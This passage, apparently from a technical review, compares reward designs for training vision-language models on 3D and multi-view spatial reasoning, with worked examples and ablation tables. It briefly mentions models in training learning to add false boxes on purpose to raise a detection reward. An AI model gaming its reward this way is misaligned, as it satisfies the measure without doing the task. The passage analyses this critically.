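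Cho and colleagues train the vision encoder on its own perception signal. They also tried a variant that gets this signal by scoring the solutions against annotated facts, as in Xiao and colleagues' Perception-R1. The encoder can then get credit for reading the image accurately even if the later reasoning fails.

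## Detect, then reason: scoring 3D positions, boxes and depth

SpatialThinker's reward scores boxes only in two dimensions. Other methods have the model state 3D positions or depths before it answers, and score those numbers. Training on these scores makes the numbers more accurate and also improves the answers, but by much less. In one project, the answers improved while the model's 3D positions got worse.

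### Two ways to answer a spatial question

In *Reinforcing Dual-Path Reasoning in Spatial Vision Language Models*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained SR-Real, a model that can answer in two ways. In language-only reasoning, it describes the scene in words and deduces the answer. In detect-then-reason, it lists the 3D centres of the relevant objects and then calculates with them. The prompt determines which it uses.

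One question asks whether a desk or a suitcase is closer to a trash can. The model places the trash can at (0.27, −0.11, 2.31), the desk at (−0.60, −0.16, 2.02) and the suitcase at (0.96, −0.23, 2.32), where the last number is the distance into the scene, presumably in metres. The squared distances from the trash can are

$$0.87^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.29^2 \approx 0.84 \;\text{(desk)}, \qquad 0.69^2 + 0.12^2 + 0.01^2 \approx 0.49 \;\text{(suitcase)},$$

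so the suitcase is closer.

Unlike most VLMs, SR-Real needs a depth map and camera data along with the image, and its detect-then-reason path works only if the question marks the objects with boxes or masks. The model therefore doesn't have to find the objects by name or judge depth from the picture alone.

After supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, Ji and colleagues trained it with GRPO on roughly 200,000 questions, half for each path. Both paths earn rewards for format and correct answers. Detect-then-reason also earns a detection reward based on the distance $d$ between the predicted and true centres:

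$$r_{\text{detect}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 0.2\left\lfloor \frac{d}{0.2} \right\rfloor\right).$$

The brackets mean rounding down, which gives the stepped score the paper describes. The reward is 1 for an error below 0.2, 0.6 for an error of 0.45, and 0 for an error of 1 or more. The paper describes no gate on this reward.

The true centres come from two sources. For indoor scenes, Ji and colleagues took 3D annotations from EmbodiedScan, a collection of scanned rooms, and projected them into each image using the known camera position. For ordinary photographs from OpenImages, they had no 3D measurements, so they estimated depth from the single photograph, cut out each object with a segmentation mask, and fitted a 3D box to the resulting cloud of points.

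| Test | Starting model | Language only | Detect, then reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR-Bench (20 spatial tasks) | 33.4 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| – estimating depth between objects, one image | 15.5 | 30.5 | 35.4 |
| – comparing distances, one image | 56.2 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| – comparing distances, several images | 56.8 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| EmbSpatial (positions in indoor scenes) | 72.5 | 79.2 | 81.3 |

Most of the improvement appears whether or not the model detects first. Detecting first adds 1.4 points on SPAR-Bench, which closely resembles the training questions, and 2.1 on EmbSpatial, with larger gains on depth and distance in single images.

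Training the model to reason in words also improves the detecting path. A model trained only to detect and then reason scored 57.2 on SPAR-Bench and 71.4 on EmbSpatial, below the 58.0 and 75.9 of a model trained only on language reasoning. Training on both raised the detecting path's scores to 60.8 and 78.8.

### A large gain in position, a small gain in answers

Ji and colleagues removed the detection reward to measure its contribution. In a separate run, they removed the region marks, so the model had to predict positions from the text of the question.

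| Training | Average position error | SPAR-Bench | EmbSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.45 | 60.6 | 78.5 |
| Without the detection reward | 0.78 | 59.9 | 76.0 |
| Without region marks | 0.67 | 59.3 | 74.8 |

The detection reward reduced the position error by 42% but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points on SPAR-Bench and 2.5 points on EmbSpatial. Ji and colleagues go too far in concluding that precise 3D grounding is essential for correct geometric reasoning, because the model without region marks located objects better than the model without the detection reward but answered less accurately.

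Some position errors may not change the answer to a question about order or direction, even if they would make a measurement wrong. If the model places everything 20% too far away and scales the other coordinates to match, every distance grows by 20%, but the suitcase is still closer to the trash can.

### Thresholds, steps and smooth scores

The shape of a score determines which errors GRPO can tell apart. Suppose a chair is 3 metres from the camera. One rollout puts it at 3.3 metres, which is 10% off, and another at 4.8 metres, which is 60% off. A strict threshold that accepts only errors below 5% gives both rollouts zero, so it can't favour the better estimate. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, use a smooth score instead:

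$$\exp\left(-2\,\frac{|\text{predicted depth} - \text{true depth}|}{\text{true depth}}\right).$$

The rewards for the two estimates are now about 0.82 and 0.30. If a group contained only these two rewards, the advantages would be +1 and −1.

| Score | 3.3 m (10% off) | 4.8 m (60% off) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 5% | 0 | 0 |
| SR-Real's steps, if only the depth is wrong | 0.8 | 0 |
| SCOUT's smooth score | 0.82 | 0.30 |
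| *Smooth Operator*, start of training | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| *Smooth Operator*, end of training | 0.0002 | 0 |

The last two rows come from a method that Jiao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Operator*, apply to final numerical answers. Its score is

$$\tilde r = \frac{2}{1 + e^{k e}},$$

where $e$ is the squared error and $k$ rises from 1 to 100 during training. For errors in metres, the error that earns half the reward shrinks from about 1.05 metres to 10 centimetres. The score therefore rewards rough estimates early on and becomes almost as strict as a threshold by the end.

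A smooth score did not help on its own. On VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos, plain GRPO reached 54.4% with a right-or-wrong reward and 53.8% with a smooth score of fixed sharpness. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's normalization, which discards the size of the differences between rewards. In a group of two, for example, rewards of 0.82 and 0.30 give the same advantages as rewards of 0.82 and 0.81.

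They therefore multiply each advantage by the response's own score. In the chair example at the start of training, advantages of +1 and −1 become +0.96 and −0.08. The multiplication raised accuracy to 55.4%, and gradually sharpening the score raised it to 60.0%. Multiplying by a number below 1 can only shrink an update. It mainly stops the model from learning much from groups in which every estimate is poor, though they say it recovers useful signals from near misses.

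### Scoring whole 3D boxes

A score based on centres ignores an object's size and orientation. *Visual Spatial Tuning* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the model give complete 3D boxes as its final answer and scores them by 3D IoU, which compares volumes instead of areas. This is much stricter for small objects. A 10-centimetre cube placed 10 centimetres to one side of its true position has an IoU of zero, but it would receive the full detection reward in SR-Real. Even a one-metre cube that is 20 centimetres off along all three axes has an IoU of only 0.34.

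The reward gives equal weight to the average IoU of the matched boxes and the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct boxes}}{\text{predicted boxes} + \text{true boxes}}.$$

A box counts as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.25. A model that finds all three objects in a room but lists nine boxes has a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.5. With IoU and recall as the reward, average precision on indoor scenes fell from 20.2 to 13.8 because the model produced too many false boxes, as SpatialThinker had in two dimensions. With IoU and F1 as the reward, average precision rose to 24.4.

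*EmbodiedMind* (2026) also includes F1 in its detection reward. When the task is only to estimate an object's dimensions, it compares the predicted and true boxes as if they had the same centre, so the score measures size alone.

### SCOUT: separate credit for boxes and depth

SCOUT trains Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write a caption, a list of objects (each with a 2D box and a depth), an analysis and an answer. The depth reward is the average of the smooth score above. The box reward is the average overlap of the matched boxes minus 0.2 for each extra box. As in *Visual-RFT++*, missed objects carry no penalty. A further reward depends on whether the untrained model can reach the right answer from the question and the reasoning, without the image.

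Zhou and colleagues normalize each reward separately and apply it to the tokens it concerns. The caption and object list receive

$$A_{\text{scene}} = 0.3\,(A_{\text{boxes}} + A_{\text{depth}}) + 0.7\,(A_{\text{answer}} + A_{\text{format}}).$$

The analysis receives a similar mixture, with the consistency reward replacing the perception rewards, and the answer receives only the last two terms. The next table shows the effect on the object list when each normalized score is +1 or −1 and all four rollouts have the right format.

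| Rollout | Boxes and depths | Answer | Advantage, answer reward only | Advantage, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accurate | Right | +1 | +1.3 |
| B | Inaccurate | Right | +1 | +0.1 |
| C | Accurate | Wrong | −1 | −0.1 |
| D | Inaccurate | Wrong | −1 | −1.3 |

Rollout C's accurate perception receives almost no penalty for its wrong answer, and B's poor perception receives almost no credit. With a perception weight above one third, C's object list would receive a positive advantage. But when Zhou and colleagues raised the perception and consistency weights to 0.5 each, average accuracy fell from 67.9% to 66.8%, and at 0.7 each it fell to 66.2%.

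Their ablations on the 3-billion-parameter model show how much the assignment of credit matters.

| Training | Average of six tests | BLINK depth test |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format rewards, ordinary reasoning | 63.9 | 65.3 |
| Answer and format rewards, structured response | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| All rewards, without separate credit | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Separate credit, but no box or depth signal | 65.7 | 71.8 |
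| Full method | 67.9 | 77.4 |

The extra rewards barely changed the average until different parts of the response received different advantages, which fits the earlier evidence that a single advantage wastes much of a perception reward. Without the box and depth signal, the box and depth scores didn't improve during training, so the other rewards didn't teach the model to report better depths. However, the depth test has only 124 questions. The full method answers eight more of them correctly than the structured response with answer and format rewards, and those eight account for nearly two fifths of its lead in the average.

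SCOUT's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 79.7% on three general spatial tests, compared with 71.6% for SpatialThinker, but SCOUT had trained on images from the same source as one of the tests. On three harder tests the two were almost equal, at 61.8% and 61.5%. On VSI-Bench questions that require a number, the score fell from 40.5 before training to 29.4 after it, while multiple-choice accuracy rose from 34.9% to 38.1%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between single images and video. The multiple-choice format of the training questions may also have contributed.

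### Rewarding geometric words

All of these rewards compare the model's geometry with a label. *SpatialReasoner* (Ma, Chou and colleagues, 2025) also tested a much simpler reward, which checks whether the reasoning contains necessary terms such as "distance" or "orientation". A response with wrong coordinates can still earn this reward if its reasoning includes those terms.

On 3DSRBench, a set of 2,100 questions about 3D scenes, a 7-billion-parameter model trained without supervised fine-tuning scored 54.6% with this reward and 54.0% without it. The difference is about 13 questions. Ma and colleagues left the reward out of their final model because fine-tuning on written solutions worked better.

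The paper reports that the reward led to coherent reasoning grounded in 3D positions, but the numbers in its own example don't follow from one another. Asked which side of a bus faces a green board, the model placed the bus at (3.97, 2.35, 17.15) and the board at (1.75, 1.65, 13.95). The vector from the bus to the board should therefore be (−2.22, −0.70, −3.20), but the model wrote (−1.70, 0.00, 0.99). It then compared angles and chose the front of the bus, while the final SpatialReasoner model chose the right side.

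### Labels estimated from one photograph

Rewarding correct geometry requires accurate labels, and depth estimated from a single photograph can be wrong. Suppose the estimator puts the chair at 3.7 metres when it is 3 metres away. Under SR-Real's stepped score, the correct answer of 3 metres gets 0.4, while an answer of 3.7 metres gets 1. Systematic errors do more harm than random ones, as they do with weak judges.

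SCOUT's depth labels can also be wrong because Zhou and colleagues took each object's depth at the centre of its 2D box. For a bicycle or an open-backed chair, that point may show the wall behind. They used the same estimates to compute the answers to distance and viewpoint questions, which make up about half of the reinforcement learning data, so a bad depth can make both the label and the answer wrong. Their automatic check could easily miss such an error because it had another model answer from the estimated scene information.

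Ma and colleagues found many factual errors in their automatic labels, despite using strong programs for segmentation, depth and object orientation. They removed cluttered scenes and borderline cases, and people checked a smaller set of 1,200 examples. Reinforcement learning worked best on the checked examples alone, while supervised fine-tuning kept improving as they added up to 24,000 unchecked ones. For rewards, a small set of accurate labels may be more useful than a large set of estimated ones.

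### Do better positions cause better answers?

Reinforcement learning raised SpatialReasoner's accuracy on 3DSRBench from 58.3% to 60.3%. But its average error in locating objects grew from 0.91 to 1.05, and its accuracy in judging their orientation fell from 35.5% to 31.0%. Ma and colleagues point out that the rewards covered only the answer and the format. Similarly, geometry scores rose while models got worse at finding named points.

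Learning to predict 3D boxes doesn't automatically help with other spatial questions either. In *Visual Spatial Tuning*, adding 3D detection to supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on the 3D part of CV-Bench from 72.6% to 78.3%, but five other spatial scores changed by at most 1.3 points. Adding descriptions of the scene's layout and direct practice with depth and distance helped much more.

Even so, inaccurate positions probably limit some answers. When Ma and colleagues gave SpatialReasoner the locations, its average error in calculating distances was 0.19, far smaller than its error in finding locations from the image. They conclude that perception still causes most of its wrong answers.

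A more direct test is to give the model the true positions. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) did this for points on two-dimensional charts. Correct coordinates improved the answers, but coordinates the models extracted themselves helped little or made them worse. Even with the correct coordinates, the models made mistakes, possibly because they lost track of which coordinates belonged to which point.

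## DR-MV3D: scoring a map built from several views

When several photographs each show part of a room, a model has to work out how they fit together before it can say where anything is. One approach is to have the model first write a map of the room and reward it for matching the true layout. DR-MV3D, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way, correctly answered 66.5% of the questions in a test of such reasoning, up from 37.8% before training. The map reward contributed only about one percentage point of that gain. Two related projects report larger effects, and an experiment with supplied 3D data helps explain which map errors are worth scoring.

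### A room as a grid

A cognitive map is a simplified view of a scene from above. *Dense Reward for Multi-View 3D Reasoning with Global Maps and Local Views* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for DR-MV3D in which the model lists objects and cameras with their positions on a 10-by-10 grid. The map also gives a facing direction (up, down, left or right) for each camera and for any object with a clear front. The table shows a map from one of the paper's training examples, without the empty rows and columns.

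| | Column 2 | Column 5 | Column 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | | Window | |
| Row 4 | | Camera 3, facing down | |
| Row 5 | Sofa | Waist bag | Display shelves |
| Row 8 | | Plush toy | |

The question is what is to the left from camera 3's viewpoint. The camera faces down the grid, so its left is the grid's right, and the answer is the display shelves. A model that didn't turn the map around would choose the sofa.

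### Four stages and four rewards

DR-MV3D starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and answers in four stages:

1. It writes the map from two to six images.
2. It chooses the view, or sequence of views, that the question depends on.
3. It converts the map to that viewpoint, so that the shelves become "forward-left" and the window "back".
4. It reasons from these directions to an answer.

The model first learns this format by supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, which a program wrote from annotations. GRPO then trains it for 600 steps, with eight rollouts per question and the reward

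$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{map}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{views}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{ans}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}}.$$

The last two terms are the usual rewards for answer and format. $R_{\text{views}}$ is the share of steps at which the model chose the same view as a reference sequence. $R_{\text{map}}$ compares the model's map with a target map:

$$R_{\text{map}} = \alpha\, s_{\text{dir}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{face}}.$$

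Here $s_{\text{dir}}$ is the share of object pairs with the right relative direction, and $s_{\text{face}}$ is the share of cameras facing the right way. Suppose the target map has a sofa, a bag and shelves in a row from left to right, and the model puts the shelves between the other two. The sofa is still to the left of both, but the bag and the shelves are in the wrong order, so $s_{\text{dir}}$ is 2/3. If every camera faces the right way and the two shares count equally, the map scores 0.83.

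Neither moving every object one cell to the right nor putting the shelves twice as far away would lower the score. The score seems to cover only objects that appear in both maps. If so, leaving out an object that is hard to place is not penalized and could raise the score.

SpatialThinker rewarded accurate boxes only when the answer was correct, but this reward does not require a correct answer. The table shows four rollouts with the right format.

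| Rollout | Map score | Right view | Right answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | 1.4 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.4 | No | Yes | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | Yes | No | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 0.4 | No | No | 0.4 | −1.41 |

B guesses the right answer from a bad map and earns the same reward as C, which gives a wrong answer from a perfect map. If B's map had scored zero, C would have earned more than B.

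### Target maps from frozen models

Few collections of photographs come with a map. When one is missing, Choi and colleagues use two frozen models to make an approximate target map. VGGT reconstructs the 3D shape of a scene from several images, and SAM3 outlines named objects in them. Combining their outputs gives each object a position in the reconstruction, and a program rounds these positions to the grid.

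Such targets can be wrong, as can the depths that other projects estimated from single photographs. The map score tolerates some errors in position, because small ones rarely change which of two objects is further left. In the one scene that Choi and colleagues show, the approximate map matched the annotated one more closely than an untrained Qwen model's map did.

However, the 66.5% result comes from training with annotated maps and views. Without those annotations, the model reached 57.7%. Rougher maps may not be the main reason for the difference. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on maps but not on the choice of views gave 53.6%, the same score the annotation-free model had before reinforcement learning.

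### Where the 28.7 points come from

The test, MindCube-Tiny, has 1,050 multiple-choice questions, and guessing gets about 35% of them right. The table shows the results as parts of the training are added one at a time.

| Training | Accuracy | Added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning on maps, views and answers | 62.4% | +24.6 |
| GRPO with answer and format rewards | 63.8% | +1.4 |
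| With the map reward | 64.9% | +1.1 |
| With the view reward as well | 66.5% | +1.6 |

Fine-tuning accounts for 86% of the gain. The map reward added 1.1 points, or about 12 questions, which could be chance. The view reward added 1.6 points, or about 17 questions, but no run used it without the map reward. Choi and colleagues also point out that the total reward stayed higher during training when it included the map and view terms, but adding positive terms would raise the total anyway.

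Within fine-tuning, too, views mattered more than maps. Training on the map from above gave 52.8%, barely more than the 51.7% from training only on answers. Training on the choice of views alone gave 58.2%, and training on everything gave 62.4%. The view determines which way is left, so a model that picks the wrong view can get directions wrong even with a perfect map.

The trained model also did better on two other tests, BLINK's multi-view questions and four kinds of question from VSI-Bench. Reinforcement learning added 1.5 points on the first and 2.9 on the second, but Choi and colleagues didn't measure each reward's effect separately on these tests. Scenes with moving objects remain a problem because the map is built as if everything stays still. In one scene, the camera moved backward while a white car came closer between frames, and the model inferred that the camera was moving forward.

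### Better maps without better answers

*Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had introduced both the MindCube questions and the idea of training a model to draw a map and then reason over it a year earlier. That work used the same 3-billion-parameter model. In the table, a map counts as exactly right if every pair of objects has the right relation once the two maps are aligned.

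| Training | Maps exactly right | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | – | 52.7% |
| Fine-tuning on maps and answers | 45.5% | 54.3% |
| Fine-tuning on maps, reasoning and answers | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| Reinforcement learning from the untrained model | 6.7% | 50.9% |
| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on all three | 35.3% | 61.3% |

The model with the most accurate maps didn't give the best answers. This was clearer in a second set of experiments, where the training maps always listed the objects in the same spatial order, such as clockwise. After fine-tuning on maps and answers, the model got 89.1% of the maps exactly right but only 54.4% of the answers. A map apparently helps little unless the model also learns to reason over it.

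Reinforcement learning gave the best answers when it followed fine-tuning, although the improvement was smaller (3.5 points, compared with 13 when starting from the untrained model). It didn't make the maps more accurate. In SpatialReasoner, answers also improved under answer rewards while the stated 3D positions got worse.

The fixed order also raised the final score after reinforcement learning from 61.3% to 70.7%, a far larger gain than DR-MV3D's map reward produced. Wang and colleagues treat this as a shortcut and use a random order for their main results. The effect of list order also makes scores from different projects hard to compare. Choi and colleagues list 53.7% for MindCube's reinforcement-learning model, well below either figure.

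### Paying for the map only when the answer is right

*OmniView-Space* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that draws its map from the viewpoint the question asks about. If the question is what lies to the right of a chair from the chair's own perspective, the chair is at the centre, facing up. The model writes the map as text, a program turns it into a picture, and the model looks at the picture while it reasons. The reward is

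$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}} + \mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}]\,\big(\alpha R_{\text{object}} + \beta R_{\text{cam}}\big).$$

The object score depends on the centres and sizes of matched objects, and the camera score depends on camera positions and directions. The targets come from a 3D reconstruction model and SAM3. Unlike DR-MV3D's reward, this reward is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in the same format, as long as the map scores aren't negative. As with SpatialThinker's gate, a good map earns nothing extra if the answer is wrong, and after fine-tuning the model still got about half of the MindCube questions wrong.

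Accuracy on MindCube-Tiny was 65.7% with the map reward and 63.6% without it. On MMSI-Bench, another test with several images per question, accuracy was 31.6% with the reward and 29.1% without it. Map accuracy rose from 39.4% to 52.9% during training with the reward, and more slowly without it. A version of the model that could call the reconstruction tools while answering reached 71.5% on MindCube-Tiny, so learning to draw maps gave only part of the benefit of measuring the scene.

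Deng, Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Active Exploring like a Pigeon*, also reward the map only when the answer is right. Their 3-billion-parameter model requests one view at a time and updates its map after each. It also writes its spatial claims as short pieces of code, such as a statement that one camera is in front of another, and a program checks them against the map. Together with rewards for the map and for requesting relevant views, these checks raised accuracy from 67% before reinforcement learning to 80.5%. Rewarding the map even when the answer was wrong lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

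Removing the map reward lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, much more than it did in DR-MV3D or OmniView-Space. Some of that loss may have little to do with maps. Deng and colleagues report that models trained without one of the three intermediate rewards sometimes failed to carry out actions and gave no valid answer.

The model answered 712 of 803 questions correctly (89%) when every position in its map was right, and 133 of 247 (54%) when at least one was wrong. As with SpatialThinker's scene graphs, difficult scenes could cause both map errors and wrong answers, so the gap doesn't show how much the map itself contributed.

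### Scoring hidden 3D tokens

Drawing a map forces the model to reduce a scene to a few words and numbers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Think with 3D*, avoid this with a model called 3DThinker, which begins its response with a short run of special tokens that don't stand for words. Twelve worked best. The model's internal activations at these positions are meant to hold the geometry of the scene. A small network, the projector, translates them into the form that VGGT uses for its own internal features, and the reward measures how similar the two are:

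$$r_{\text{3D}} = \frac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(F_{\text{hidden}}, F_{\text{VGGT}})\big).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A cosine of 0.8 gives a score of 0.9, and unrelated features still get 0.5. The total reward adds this score to the answer and format rewards with equal weight and no gate. The method needs no annotated maps.

| Training of 3DThinker, 3B | MindCube-Tiny |
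|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without the answer reward | 64.2% |
| Reinforcement learning without the 3D reward | 68.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with all rewards | 75.2% |

Adding the 3D reward to the answer reward raised the score by 6.9 points. Without the 3D reward, reinforcement learning hardly improved on fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower score to the lack of a stable constraint on the hidden tokens. If the tokens drifted away from useful geometry in that run, some of the 6.9-point gain came from preventing that drift.

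A person can see that a map has the shelves on the wrong side, check whether the answer follows from it, or correct it and see whether the answer changes. The problem was also visible when SpatialThinker's model filled its scene graphs with invented objects. With hidden tokens, a high similarity score doesn't show which objects the model has confused or whether its reasoning used the tokens.

Chen and colleagues recover some of this by turning the projected features into point clouds, which roughly show the scene and are often clearest around the objects in the question. However, the projector also receives ordinary features from the image encoder, so much of the point cloud's shape could come from those even if the hidden tokens held little information. Swapping in hidden tokens from a different scene would test this and also show whether the answer depends on the hidden tokens.

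### Which errors change the answer

Whether a map is worth scoring depends partly on how much a better map would help. Kocour, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Structured 3D Scene Representations Improve VLM Spatial Reasoning*, without training any model. They gave Gemini 3.8 Flash videos of rooms along with a text list of the objects and their 3D boxes. On 800 VSI-Bench questions, accuracy was 68.6% from the video alone, 74.5% with a list they built from the images using existing 3D vision models, and 94.8% with the true list.

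They then added errors to the true list, one kind at a time. The table shows how many points of accuracy Gemini lost on questions about specific objects, and the loss in F1, which counts a box as correct if it has the right name and a 3D IoU of at least 0.25.

| Change to the true list | Accuracy lost | F1 lost |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the question doubled in size | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| Object in the question missing | 17.7 | 9.1 |
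| Object in the question moved by 1 metre | 14.5 | 12.6 |
| Object in the question listed twice | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Unrelated objects added | 1.7 | 20.2 |
| No list at all | 26.2 | 100 |

F1 penalizes unrelated objects most, although they barely affect the answers. Lists made by real systems show the same mismatch. One from ConceptGraphs had about the same F1 as Kocour and colleagues' own list, but it contained every object named in the question for only 5% of questions, compared with 31% for theirs. The ConceptGraphs list improved accuracy by 0.9 points, while theirs improved it by 5.9.

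A reward based on such a score could therefore largely reflect errors that don't matter. Giving more weight to the objects in the question, as SpatialThinker did by trimming its graphs, should help. DR-MV3D's map score may have the opposite problem if it ignores missing objects, since these were among the errors that hurt performance most. The score also ignores size and distance, but this is less of a concern on MindCube, where questions are multiple-choice. Doubling an object's size lowered Gemini's performance by 45.7 points on questions with numerical answers but had no clear effect on multiple-choice ones.

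A reward still has to penalize extra objects, because a model in training can learn to add them on purpose, as SpatialThinker did.

Wrong maps can also mislead a model that has the images. When an error in the list pointed to a particular wrong answer, Gemini gave that answer 66.4% of the time, compared with 21.5% when it had only the video. Training a model to rely on its map could make it more vulnerable to mistakes in that map.

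Asking Gemini to draw its own cognitive map before answering did not change its accuracy (0.0 points). A map drawn from the model's own perception contains that perception's mistakes, so a map reward helps little unless it improves the perception or how the model uses it. OmniView-Space's maps became more accurate, but Choi and colleagues report only how the map reward affected DR-MV3D's answers, not its maps.

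Small models may need especially accurate maps. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 16.8 points from the true list but only 0.5 from the list built from images, too little to distinguish from zero. Fine-tuning might help it use a list that contains errors, since it had not been trained on such lists. Larger models need less help on these questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash answers 92.4% of MindCube-Tiny correctly from the images alone.
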